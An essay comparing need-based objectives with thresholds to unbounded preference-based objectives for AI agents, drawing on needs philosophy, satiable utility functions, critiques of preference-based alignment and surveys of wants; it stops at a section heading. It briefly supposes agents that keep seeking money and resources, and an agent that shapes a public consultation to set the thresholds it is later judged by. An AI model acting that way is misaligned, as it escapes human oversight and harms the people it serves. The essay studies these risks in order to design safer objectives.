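# Needs with thresholds or unlimited preferences: which makes a safer objective?

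## Needs, preferences and what an objective tells an agent to do

Moral philosophers and welfare economists distinguish what people need from what they want. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not she wants it. A want, or preference, is what she desires or ranks above an alternative, whatever her reason. Governments have to decide how far to serve each, and so does anyone who writes an objective for an artificial agent, meaning the rule or function by which the agent ranks outcomes. Needs look attractive as a basis for an objective because many seem to have a limit. A person can have enough food, for example. The wish to have more of what one prefers has no built-in limit, and a powerful agent could go very far in trying to satisfy it.

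Suppose a town hands its budget and public works to a capable agent. The council could tell the agent to satisfy residents' preferences as far as possible, or to ensure that nobody in the town lacks food, shelter or care. For the first few months, the two instructions would probably lead to much the same work, since hungry people mostly want food. But the work would differ for some residents. A man who has gone without a dentist for so long that he no longer thinks of asking for one still needs dental care, while his neighbour with three cars wants a fourth he doesn't need. The work would also differ once everyone has food, a home and care, and can count on keeping them. At that point, an agent that serves needs seems to have nothing further to gain, while an agent that serves preferences can still gain by providing the fourth car, and then a fifth if the neighbour wants one.

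### What makes something a need

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that an arsonist needs a match, but this gives nobody a reason to hand him one. The philosopher David Wiggins deals with such cases by separating two senses of "need". In the instrumental sense, a person can need something for any purpose, including arson. In the categorical sense, the purpose is always to avoid harm, and this is part of the word's meaning. We can sensibly ask what Mary needs a hat for, and learn that she burns easily, but we wouldn't ask what a baby needs a clean diaper for. Wiggins gives most of the moral weight to what he calls vital needs: going without does grave harm, the person can't adapt to manage without, and there are few or no substitutes. Insulin clearly meets these conditions, while a commuter's car may or may not, depending on whether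 buses could replace it.

The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1965 that the concept of need is redundant. On his view, every claim that A needs X is short for "A needs X in order to Y", and the interesting moral questions are all about Y. He conceded that when people speak of human needs, the context usually limits Y to something like health. But the need still derives from that goal, so one might as well argue about health directly. Wiggins replies that Barry conflates the two senses of need. In the categorical sense, avoiding harm is part of what it is for something to be a need, so it is a mistake to treat it as a separate goal that explains the need.

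That reply depends a good deal on what "need" means, and Fletcher challenges it on this point in *Needing and Necessity*. He argues that the word has the same meaning in "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination". In his view, "need" works like "must" in that it expresses what some standard requires, and only the standard changes from sentence to sentence. If the morally special needs are whatever a person must have to escape harm, then they matter morally because of the harm, and need is not fundamental.

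McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, defends needs without relying on two senses of the word. He accepts that whatever anyone needs, they need for something, but denies that this "something" has to be anybody's end, goal or purpose. A plant has no purposes, yet it needs water and will be harmed without it, even if nobody cares what happens to it. *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, a later paper by McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, turns the idea into a test, on which a need is absolute if the one who has it cannot give it up. A novelist who abandons her novel loses her need for a quiet room to write it in, but a hunger striker who refuses food for weeks still needs it throughout.

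Barry's objection matters less for writing an objective than for moral theory. If he is right and needs matter only because serious harm matters, the designer can write "avoid serious harm" into the objective as the fixed end. But the designer can't leave the end open, because an agent told to meet needs of every kind would have to supply the arsonist with a match. The test of whether a person could give up the need is useful here because it excludes the match without a list of forbidden purposes.

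In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) judges Wiggins's account inadequate and offers two replacements. One matters for an agent that plans under uncertainty because it analyses needs probabilistically. On this analysis, needing something means that the expected quality of one's life depends on it in a certain way. A family could then presumably need a smoke alarm even if their house will probably never burn.

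### Doyal and Gough's theory

Len Doyal and Ian Gough give the most developed account of which needs people have in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), and Gough (2014) restates their argument in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*. They define serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the ...", whatever that vision is. Since people pursue nearly all their goals among other people, this harm amounts to being unable to take part in social life. Doyal and Gough then ask what anyone must have to pursue any goals at all, and they arrive at two basic needs.

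Physical health is one of the two basic needs. Survival alone is not enough, because a patient in a deep coma on life support survives but cannot pursue anything. The other is autonomy, the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on mental health, on understanding the culture one lives in, and on having real opportunities to act in ways that matter in that society. An agent that kept the whole town in excellent health but locked indoors would leave the need for autonomy unmet, so even an agent that serves needs has to leave residents room to choose.

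Needs in this theory are the same everywhere, but satisfiers, the particular goods, services and relationships that meet them, vary. For example, rice meets the need for nutrition in one place and bread in another. Doyal and Gough link needs to satisfiers through "universal satisfier characteristics", properties such as calories that make a satisfier work in any culture. They sort these characteristics into eleven intermediate needs. Six of these, such as clean water and protective housing, mainly serve health, and five, such as security in childhood and appropriate education, mainly serve autonomy. One intermediate need cannot substitute for another, so extra schooling cannot make up for a lack of food.

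The theory has to be useful at the intermediate level, between abstract goals and specific goods. Soper argues in *A Theory of Human Need*, her discussion of the book, that the more a theory of universal needs keeps to abstract goals, the less it offends cultural relativists and the less it helps anyone make policy. The town's agent faces the same problem. "Health and autonomy" gives it almost nothing to measure, and "rice" is wrong if the town eats bread. It could act on calories per resident per day, provided someone has settled how many are enough.

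### A fact about the body and a fact about the mind

A diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. Doyal and Gough use this case to show that whether a person needs something depends on her body and what the thing does, not on what she believes. Whether she prefers Bowie to the Beatles, by contrast, depends entirely on her attitudes. Philosophers express the difference by saying that a want, unlike a need, can depend on how its object is described. If insulin is the hormone that a healthy pancreas makes, then anyone who needs insulin needs that hormone. But a person may want insulin without wanting "the hormone a healthy pancreas makes", because she doesn't know they are the same.

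An agent can therefore learn what residents prefer by asking them or watching what they choose, but to learn what they need, it has to know some medicine and social science and find out how people actually live. McLeod and colleagues conclude that people can know their desires by introspection but not their needs, so they can be sincerely mistaken about what they need. Working from needs protects the man who has stopped hoping for a dentist, whom an agent working from wishes would overlook. Economists and philosophers call his condition adaptive preference, meaning that people adjust their desires to what they can get. But working from needs also gives a good deal of authority to whoever diagnoses them, so Gough wants experts' knowledge combined with the experience of the people whose needs are in question.

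Ordinary speakers don't reliably share the philosophers' concept of need. In a survey study, *Broad, subjective, relative*, participants strongly denied that basic needs must be objective or universal, and they linked basic needs more closely to flourishing than to avoiding serious harm. The researchers suspect that some participants were thinking of satisfiers, the particular things that meet a need, such as sushi when the question was about food. Even so, an agent that took its concept of need from everyday speech would probably end up with one that is broader and much closer to preference than Wiggins or Gough intend.

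### Bounded, satiable, satisficing

So far the difference between needs and preferences has been about which things count. An objective also has to rank outcomes, including uncertain ones, and the usual tool is expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, one multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and adds up the products, as Wiggins (2005) explains in a note in *An Idea we Cannot do Without*. A maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest total.

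Let x be the number of sacks of rice a household has stored, and suppose ten sacks will last the household through the winter. We can compare three objectives.

| Objective | Value at 10 sacks | Value at 11 sacks | Bounded? | Satiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) = x | 10 | 11 | No | No |
| u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) | 0.99995 | 0.99998 | Yes, ceiling of 1 | No |
| u(x) = min(x, 10) | 10 | 10 | Yes, ceiling of 10 | Yes, from x = 10 |

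An objective is bounded if its value cannot rise above some finite ceiling, and satiable if some attainable outcome cannot be improved on. The middle function is bounded but not satiable, because it approaches 1 without ever reaching it. An eleventh sack adds only about 0.00003, but a maximizer acts on any difference, however small. If nothing else in the objective counts against taking more sacks, the maximizer will take the eleventh and the thousandth as well. With min(x, 10), the eleventh sack adds nothing.

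Bounding an agent's objective changes how it treats risk. Suppose an agent can choose between ten sacks for certain and a coin toss for thirty sacks or none. Under u(x) = x, the toss has an expected utility of 15 and the certain option 10, so the agent takes the toss and risks leaving the household with nothing for the winter. Under min(x, 10), the toss is worth 5 and the certain option 10. Under 1 − e^(−x), the toss is worth about a half and the certain option nearly one. The agent therefore keeps the ten sacks under both bounded objectives.

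Satisficing changes how the agent chooses and leaves its utility function as it is. A satisficer accepts any option whose value reaches a set level. With u(x) = x and a level of 10, it may take ten sacks or ten thousand. When outcomes are certain and ten sacks are within reach, it accepts exactly the options that a maximizer of min(x, 10) ranks joint first. The two behave differently when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan delivers ten sacks with probability 95 per cent and otherwise none, and another does so with probability 99 per cent. Under min(x, 10), the plans have expected values of 9.5 and 9.9. A maximizer has to take the second, and would drop it for a plan at 99.9 per cent. A satisficer with a level of 9 can accept whichever plan it finds first.

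Whether an objective has a limit is a separate question from whether it concerns needs. A collector who wants ten stamps and no more has a satiable preference, but nobody would call it a need. An agent could also have an unbounded objective over food, which people do need. Wiggins makes a related point against economists who answer talk of needs with the law of diminishing marginal utility, the rule that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. He replies that the law favours the earlier units of any benefit and doesn't separate things needed from things desired. In standard consumer theory, as Gough describes it, people can tire of a single good, but there is no limit to the satisfaction they can get from different ones, and a larger bundle of goods is assumed always to rank above a smaller one. If needs make a safer objective, part of the reason may be that the objective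 function levels off once they are met, a feature a designer could also give to objectives about other things.

### Why alignment research works with preferences

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. "Values" is a vague word, and preferences offered researchers a way to make it precise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the appeal of preferences to rational choice theory. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that any set of preferences obeying certain axioms behaves like the maximization of expected utility, so a single function can represent everything a person cares about. Preferences can also be inferred from recorded choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each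 person picks, fit a reward function to those choices, and train the model to score well on it.

The fitting usually assumes that people choose noisily, with the probability of a choice c given by

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how consistently the person goes for the better option. At β = 0 the picks are random. At β = 1, a person facing two answers one unit of utility apart picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 5 about 99 per cent. Nothing in this formula rules out satiation: someone with enough rice would pick ten sacks over eleven half the time, and the fitted function would go flat. The trouble lies in what the record leaves out. A steady choice of insulin and a steady choice of a favourite brand of coffee look alike in the data. The philosopher Henry Shue, whom Gough quotes, complained that economics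 likewise files an epicure's wish for more seasoning and a starving child's wish for water under the same heading.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. It finds that 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values, 87 per cent use utility maximization explicitly or implicitly, and 79 per cent never say what they mean by values. These figures are probably somewhat high for alignment research as a whole, because the team drew its sample from papers citing four well-known works, all of which train models on human preference data.

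Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this "preferentist" approach for several reasons. People build their preferences out of reasons and values, so the preferences are not basic, and they shift with time and context. Some values can't be measured on one scale, so a single utility function can't represent them. As Herbert Simon argued, people often satisfice, while the models assume they optimize. Expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, and adding up many people's preferences may not reflect their welfare.

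An objective built from needs would answer some of this, because it specifies which claims count without waiting for people to form the right wishes. It helps much less with aggregation, since a town short of money still has to decide whose needs to meet first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social role, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, surveys further proposals, including richer descriptions of the values behind a choice and methods for helping people and AI systems understand each other better. These proposals change what a system learns about people but don't specify when people have enough.

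Human and Watkins (2022) had earlier called directly for "needs-aware" AI, observing that machine learning mostly relies on models in which needs play no central part. They distinguish needs from wants and from satisfiers much as Gough does. Their example of a need is the gap between the nutrition a person must have to function well and the nutrition she is getting. This gap falls to zero when she has enough, so it comes close to a satiable objective, though they write down no function and say they are opening a discussion and have no answers to propose. In a companion editorial, *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) describe the aim as a move from chasing wants to serving needs, and warn that an AI system with authority to determine a patient's needs would hold far more power than one that only offers options.

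Their definition is wider than Wiggins's in that it covers organizations as well as people. It counts as a need whatever a system requires to function well, so a company needs customers. Without a rule that puts people first, an agent using this definition could treat a firm's missed sales target as the same kind of shortfall as a child's missed meal.

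## Whether needs can be met in full, and who sets the level

An objective built from needs gives an agent a stopping point only if those needs can be met in full. Gough thinks they can, and he lists satiability among the features that separate needs from preferences. This seems obvious for drinking water but much less so for medicine. Someone also has to set the level at which a need counts as met, and whoever sets it has a good deal of power over what the agent does.

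### Principles with a point of completion

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes satiable principles, which people can fulfil completely, from insatiable ones, which they can always fulfil to a higher degree. As Edward (2022) explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, Raz thinks we can finish making people happy but can never finish maximizing their pleasure. Raz criticizes the utilitarian tradition for treating the first aim as if it were the second.

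Raz also calls a principle diminishing if the reasons it gives us grow weaker as we come closer to fulfilling it. For example, we have a stronger reason to feed a starving man than to feed one who skipped lunch. The rice function from the previous section, min(x, 10), is satiable but not diminishing, because every sack up to the tenth counts equally, while 1 − e^(−x) is diminishing but not satiable, because it never reaches its maximum.

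Raz claimed that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are both satiable and diminishing. He admitted that this conclusion was sweeping and that he could support it only by showing that one popular candidate for a fundamental principle has both properties. His remarks on equality show why the claim appeals to people who think in terms of needs. He argued that inequality troubles us mostly because some people are hungry or in need, and that comparing them with their neighbours matters because it shows how bad their hunger is. If he is right, this concern ends once nobody is hungry, even if some people still eat far better than others.

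Edward argues that this view is inconsistent with what Raz wrote in 2003 about saving lives. A lifeguard sees three people drowning on one side and two on the other, and he can't reach both groups. Most people would say that he has no reason to do the impossible, and should save the three because three lives are worth more than two. Raz instead holds that the lifeguard has a reason to save all five, because every life is valuable. The closer he gets to complying fully with that reason the better, so he should save the three. On this reasoning, morality can demand something that nobody is able to do. But Edward thinks the obvious motive for calling moral principles satiable is the belief that we ought to do only what we can. Edward concludes that since Raz accepts impossible demands, he has to be open to insatiable principles as well.

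This objection probably fails against Raz's definition. "Save everyone who is drowning" is complete once all five people are safe on the beach. The lifeguard can't save them all alone, but a second lifeguard would solve the problem, whereas no number of lifeguards could complete "maximize pleasure". Edward anticipates this kind of distinction and replies that Raz still has no way to exclude insatiable principles. That seems correct, but it only shows that Raz hasn't proved his sweeping claim, as Raz had more or less admitted.

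The lifeguard case matters more for someone writing an objective. An agent that has to save all five people but can save only three always has more to gain, so it has a reason to keep looking for a faster boat. A need with a definite top level gives an agent a stopping point only if the agent can reach that level with the resources it has.

### From calories to a threshold

Gough describes a mechanism that would give needs an upper limit. Inputs such as food or security in childhood improve a person's health or autonomy, but each further unit helps less than the one before, and beyond a certain point more brings no benefit. He and Doyal call that point the "minimum optimorum", or "minopt", and use it as the threshold for each intermediate need.

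In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman needs 2,000 kilocalories of food a day for a healthy life but has only 1,500. We can measure her health by how many days in a 30-day month she is well enough to do a normal day's work. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern Gough describes.

| Kilocalories a day | Days fit for work per month | Gain from the last 250 kilocalories |
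|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | – |
| 1,250 | 18 | 8 |
| 1,500 | 24 | 6 |
| 1,750 | 28 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 2 |
| 2,250 | 30 | 0 |

The threshold here is 2,000 kilocalories a day. The woman is 500 short, and closing that gap would give her six more days of work a month. If an agent has 250 spare kilocalories a day, giving them to her would add four days, while giving them to someone who has only 1,000 would add eight and so do more good. Giving them to someone who already has 2,000 would do no good.

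Gough's mechanism combines two claims, that returns shrink and that they eventually reach zero. If they only shrink, a maximizer will keep delivering meals, as it kept storing rice under 1 − e^(−x). Returns on food very plausibly do reach zero, because a body can use only so much of it.

Some satisfiers do harm beyond a certain amount. Gough mentions vitamins A and D, which have a maximum threshold as well as a minimum. American dietary guidelines recommend 700 micrograms of vitamin A a day for an adult woman and advise her to take no more than 3,000 micrograms of the preformed kind, which is found in liver. So min(x, 10) is too simple for some needs, because it treats any surplus as harmless. The threshold also differs between people. A builder needs more than 2,000 kilocalories a day and a toddler needs fewer, so an agent would have to use different thresholds for different groups.

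### Why Gough chooses an optimum

With 1,750 kilocalories a day, the woman in the table would be fit for work on 28 days a month. That might be enough if needs cover only a bare minimum, but Doyal and Gough set the level higher. They reject both an absolute minimum and whatever standard the local culture accepts, and choose what they call an optimum. People reach it when their health and autonomy allow them to keep taking part, as fully as their potential permits, in the activities that matter most to their interests.

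Soper explains that this optimum has two levels. At the "participation optimum", people have enough health and autonomy to choose what they will take part in within their own culture. The higher, "critical" optimum requires what Gough calls critical autonomy, the ability to compare the rules of one's own culture with those of other cultures, work with other people to change one's own culture's rules and, in the extreme case, leave for another culture. Critical autonomy requires some political freedom as well as food and schooling.

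Doyal and Gough measure the optimum by the best level of need satisfaction that anyone in the world has reached, or by a higher level if current resources make one feasible. Gough names the Scandinavian countries as good examples. For poorer countries they use a "constrained optimum", the best level that countries at a similar stage of development have reached. Writing in the late 1980s, they chose Costa Rica as the model for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones.

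There are good reasons to prefer a level that some country has already reached to a bare minimum. An agent that aimed only at survival could stop while half the town was too weak to work. Local custom is no better a guide, because where most people are underfed, being underfed is normal. We also know that the higher level is possible, because a country has reached it.

The optimum is harder to justify than the minimum. Doyal and Gough derive needs from the avoidance of serious harm, and a person can be much less healthy than the average Swede without suffering serious harm. The higher the threshold, the less convincing the claim that any shortfall is an unmet need. The threshold also rises when the leading country improves, so it depends partly on what other people have achieved, not only on what a body requires.

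Gough notes that optimising is not the same as maximising. An agent optimising someone's food intake will stop at 2,000 kilocalories, because that amount produces the best result. But if more input always improves the result, no amount is best, and an agent told to optimise people's health has the same reason to continue as one told to maximise it.

### Health care and the bottomless pit

Gough concedes that health care is a problem for his account, because huge resources can produce marginal improvements in health. He sees the same problem, to a lesser extent, in education and economic security.

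Suppose a town's first million pounds of medical spending gives its residents 1,000 extra years of healthy life. Each further million adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the second adds 100 years and the third adds 10. The total can never reach 1,112 years, so the benefit is bounded, but every extra million still adds something. An agent that maximizes healthy years, and has no other use for the money, will therefore spend all of it on medicine and try to get more money.

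The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "bottomless pit" for the objection that some needs can never be met in full. Kidney dialysis and organ transplants are already very expensive, and medical research keeps producing new ways to extend or improve life, so medical needs seem insatiable in principle. The objection becomes stronger if we also count the enormous number of people in other countries who lack basic health care. But an agent with enough resources could meet those people's unmet needs, which are huge but finite, whereas medical progress keeps adding to what doctors could do.

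Philosophers who defend needs usually reply that the objection treats needs as all or nothing. They argue that the weight of a need depends on how the people involved are related, what resources are available, and how much meeting it would burden others. A country might therefore owe its citizens dialysis without owing them every experimental drug. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that needs ask too much of us, but it does less to support the claim that needs are satiable. Even when other considerations outweigh a need for treatment, the need remains unmet, so an agent that aims to meet needs still has something to gain by finding more money.

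Another reply is to fix a level of health care and count the need as met once people reach it. Gough's standard of the best level reached anywhere would do this, and so would a limit on cost. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, has long used a limit of roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health. Such a limit does give an agent a place to stop, but people chose it because the money has other uses. They didn't discover it by studying patients, as a nutritionist might discover that a woman needs 2,000 kilocalories a day.

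A fixed level also doesn't suit individual patients. A woman with kidney failure will die without dialysis, and she can't adapt or find a substitute, so her need is vital in Wiggins's sense. She still has that need even though her town has reached Scandinavian averages. Her need has a top level, just as the lifeguard's task does, but not every patient's need can be met in full. When a disease has no known treatment, nobody can reach that level at present, and an agent that counts that patient's need as unmet will have work to do for as long as the patient lives.

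### Status, and needs that follow other needs

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. Absolute needs are those we feel whatever the situation of other people. Relative needs are those we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. Keynes thought relative needs might well be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. But he thought absolute needs might soon be satisfied, in the sense that people would rather put their further energies into non-economic purposes.

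Extra resources can't meet everyone's relative needs. If two neighbours each want the larger house, an agent that enlarges one house leaves the other neighbour's need unmet, and it can keep enlarging each house in turn until it runs out of materials. However, most of what Keynes calls relative needs are wants on the definition used here, because people don't suffer serious harm when they fail to outrank their neighbours.

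Some needs depend on how other people live. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher who developed the capability approach to well-being, counts being able to appear in public without shame among the things that matter to a person's life. The political philosopher David Miller defines needs by what a person must have to live a minimally decent life in her own society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes literacy a need in any technologically advanced society, though it may not have been one in a medieval village. The standard can rise as a society changes, but at any given time everyone can reach it together, unlike a competitive goal such as being the best-read person in town.

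The psychologist Abraham Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) raises a different doubt. It arranges human needs in an order, from food and other bodily needs through safety, love and esteem to self-actualization, or becoming everything one is capable of becoming. Once people have satisfied one need fairly well, even if not completely, it stops driving their behaviour and a higher one takes over. As an illustration, Maslow supposed that the average citizen had satisfied perhaps 85 per cent of bodily needs, 70 per cent of safety needs, 50 per cent of love needs, 40 per cent of esteem needs and 10 per cent of the need for self-actualization. On this view, people always need something, however much they already have.

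Gough rejects Maslow's theory because it explains what motivates people, and people don't always want what they need. When a well-fed woman starts to long for recognition, Maslow's theory describes a change in what motivates her, but we would need a further argument to show that she will suffer serious harm without recognition.

Needs would not be insatiable just because new ones appear once earlier ones are met. If the list of needs is finite and each has a level that people can reach, then someone can meet them all, in whatever order they appear. Maslow's list has five items and Doyal and Gough's has eleven. But the last item on Maslow's list, self-actualization, may have no such level. A person who learns the violin becomes capable of playing pieces that she couldn't attempt before, so she may never become everything she could be. Doyal and Gough leave self-actualization off their list,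 which is a large part of why their needs can be met in full.

### How much money people would choose

Needs would have less of an advantage if wants were satiable too. Economics textbooks commonly present unlimited wants as a fact about people, but the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno could find little evidence for it. In 2022, they published a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes the design. The researchers asked people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", whether or not they could achieve it, and to consider how much money they wanted in it. People then chose a prize in an imaginary lottery, with the same chance of winning whatever they chose, because the long hours, risk or crime usually involved in earning a fortune might otherwise have affected their answers.

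The eight prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before. At the time, the top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain and Bongiorno reasoned that people with unlimited wants should always choose it. Between 8 and 39 per cent did, depending on the country. In most countries, the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less.

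Bain reports that gender, education and social position made no meaningful difference. Younger people chose the top prize more often than older people, though this varied between countries. People also chose it more often in countries where the culture accepts inequality and puts more weight on the group. Almost 40 per cent of Indonesians chose it, for example, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of people in the UK. According to the University of Exeter's announcement of the study, China didn't fit the pattern, since it scores high on both measures but few people there chose the top prize.

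These results are good evidence against the claim that everyone always wants more money, but weaker evidence that people's wants have a definite limit. The lottery was imaginary, and people may have chosen a smaller sum because $100 billion sounds greedy or troublesome. In an experiment with real money, Serdarevic and Tjøtta (2022) asked 2,891 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Croatia how much they would like to receive if they were drawn for a cash prize of 100 dollars, euros or pounds. Taking less would not leave more for anyone else in the experiment, yet 28 per cent chose less than the full amount. They probably had some reason for taking less other than having no use for the money, and some people in the lottery study may have had the same reason.

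The choice of the top prize is also hard to interpret. People who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, but they did not rank helping others higher among their values. If they meant what they said, some of their apparently unlimited wants were responses to other people's needs.

Even a limited want can be far too large to satisfy for everyone. Giving ten million dollars to each of the world's eight billion people would take 80 quadrillion dollars, about 800 times what the world economy produces in a year. Giving each person one million dollars would still take about 80 years of output. An agent serving limited wants of this size couldn't finish its task for a very long time.

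### What the economists replied

Some economists responded by pointing to earlier work by Richard Easterlin. He had used a large American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which goods on a list of ten they had and which they wanted. The list included a second car, a vacation home and nice clothes. On average, people wanted about two more of the goods than they had, and this gap stayed the same as they grew richer, so Easterlin concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes.

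This is a more direct test of whether new wants replace old ones, because someone who would be content with $10 million today might want $20 million after getting it. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the survey and argued that Easterlin had relied on highly selective parts of the data. Using all 11,865 participants, they found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

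According to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, journal reviewers objected that a list of ten goods can't include everything a person might want. Bain replies that nobody held this against Easterlin, who used the same list. That is a fair complaint about the reviewers, but it doesn't answer their objection. A rich person who owns all ten goods has to report no unfulfilled wants, even if he wants a yacht. The list may therefore account for some of the decline in unfulfilled wants at higher incomes.

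Bain and Bongiorno have a better answer from two other survey questions, which asked whether people wanted a lot of money and whether they wanted a job that paid much more than average. Only about half wanted either. Since money can buy things that aren't on the list, this suggests that many people have limited economic wants. The proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the limit seems to depend partly on the society people live in.

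Bain also quotes a journal editor who rejected the paper, saying that hardly any economists believe in literal non-satiation. Bain takes this as evidence that textbooks teach something their authors don't believe. A more charitable reading is that economists often need only a weaker assumption, that people would prefer a little more of something to what they have now. This can be true of nearly everyone on an ordinary income, even if most of them would want no more than $10 million.

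When an agent serves many people, a minority with unlimited wants can make its objective impossible to meet in full. Suppose the agent adds up how far it has satisfied each person's preferences, with no upper limit on what any one person can contribute to the total. If three quarters of the town have everything they want and one quarter always want more, the agent can always raise the total by giving that quarter more. This would be true even if only one resident had unlimited wants. So the survey evidence corrects a common view about human nature, but the objective of satisfying everyone's preferences still can't be met in full unless the designer also limits how much each person's preferences can count.

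### Who draws the list and the line

Doyal and Gough's list is one of many. Gough cites a survey by the development scholar Sabina Alkire, who found 39 lists of the dimensions of human development, and he is reassured by how much they overlap. In *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, he compares three of them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list centres on affiliation, bodily integrity and practical reason, while the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci list relatedness, competence and autonomy. Both are close to Gough's own participation, health and autonomy. This agreement is encouraging, particularly because the psychologists reached their list independently, but it is only about which needs belong on the list. People who agree that health belongs there can still disagree about how much health is enough.

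Critics of needs also ask why anyone else should make these decisions for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher James Griffin's example in which a group of scholars can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment that would improve their health. Exercise looks like a need, while the library looks like a want because it depends on aims peculiar to scholars. Yet the scholars would rather have the library. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that someone is obliged to give them the equipment when they value it less. Since the well-being at stake is theirs, they should decide how much their needs matter compared with everything else in their lives.

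A defender of needs has a partial answer. If the scholars are already healthy enough, the equipment serves no unmet need and the conflict disappears. The case is harder if they are seriously unfit and know it. But autonomy is also a need on Doyal and Gough's theory, and ignoring an informed choice damages it. Sen's distinction between fasting and starving also helps. Both involve going without food, but a person who is fasting could eat if she chose. An agent could therefore aim to put food, treatment and exercise within everyone's reach and leave people free to refuse them. This wouldn't suit small children, who can't yet make such choices.

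In *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, Gough proposes a "dual strategy" that combines expert knowledge with lived experience. A nutritionist can tell a town how much iron children need, but parents know which foods their children will eat and which shops they can get to. Gough accepts compromise between the two groups over satisfiers, the specific means of meeting needs, but not over the general character of basic needs. Residents can therefore argue about how to protect their health, but they cannot decide that health is not a basic need.

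How well this works depends on who takes part in the discussion and how freely they can speak. Gough wants the debate to be as informed, participatory and free of vested interests as possible, but admits that unequal power will get in the way in practice. The same difficulty would arise if an artificial agent ran the consultation, because it could influence the threshold by which people later judged its work by choosing whom to ask and how to summarize the replies.

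Consulting the public could also bring in the broader concept of need that ordinary speakers seem to hold. *Broad, subjective, relative*, by Thomas Pölzler, Tobu Tomabechi and Ivar Hannikainen, reports evidence for this concept from three studies of English speakers recruited online. In one, 314 people chose between pairs of opposite statements about basic needs. Half of them saw statements about what basic needs must be like. Of this group, 73 per cent agreed that meeting basic needs must always help us survive, and 54 per cent that it must always help us grow or live well. Only 43 per cent thought that meeting them must prevent serious harm, and 37 per cent that it must support autonomy.

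Ninety per cent of the same group said that people can be mistaken about their own basic needs, yet no more than 17 per cent said that these needs are independent of what people believe. These answers seem to conflict, because it is hard to see how I could be wrong about my needs if they depend entirely on my beliefs. The researchers suggest that people may think some needs depend on beliefs and others don't.

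In another of the studies, 93 people explained basic needs in their own words. Of these explanations, 67 mentioned survival, 31 flourishing, seven avoiding harm, and two autonomy. When the researchers asked people what basic needs came to mind, all 95 who answered named food and 84 named water, but 22 also named companionship and 20 love. Pölzler and Hannikainen found that people treat some basic needs as more typical than others and recognize the typical ones faster. They suspect that people judge whether something is a basic need by how much it resembles familiar examples such as food, in which case there may be no simple definition of a basic need.

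An agent that took its list of needs from these answers would have two problems. Hardly anyone mentioned autonomy, which is half of Doyal and Gough's theory and the part that prevents an agent from keeping a healthy town locked indoors. And if flourishing counts as a basic need, it is unclear when anyone has enough, since a person can nearly always flourish more. A broader concept of need makes it harder to say that needs can be met in full.

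It also matters which members of the public the agent asks. *Broad, subjective, relative* describes earlier work in which people with higher incomes had narrower ideas of basic needs than people with lower incomes. The researchers suggest this may be because richer people are more likely to pay for meeting needs and poorer people are more likely to receive help. Academics and software developers tend to earn more than average, so a threshold they set among themselves could well be too low. All the participants spoke English, and answers in other languages may differ.

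The philosopher Ben Davies questions whether any single threshold can be right for everyone. People who believe that justice requires everyone to have enough must explain why the threshold belongs at one point and not slightly higher or lower. Some look for goods that everybody needs, but Davies argues that this tends to produce a threshold that is too low or that fails to accommodate people with significant cognitive disabilities. Doyal and Gough's stress on informed choice may be open to the second criticism, since some people will never be able to make the choices their standard describes. Davies instead considers a separate threshold for each person, based on whether that person finds her life tolerable.

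This would reduce the risk of paternalism, because each person's own view of her life would set the level. But it brings back some of the problems with preferences. The man who has stopped hoping for a dentist may find his life tolerable, while someone with very expensive tastes may find a comfortable life intolerable. Davies defends his proposal against both objections. Expensive tastes are the greater danger for an agent, because it could have to keep building for one person who would tolerate nothing less than a palace.

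## Ways to write an objective with a threshold

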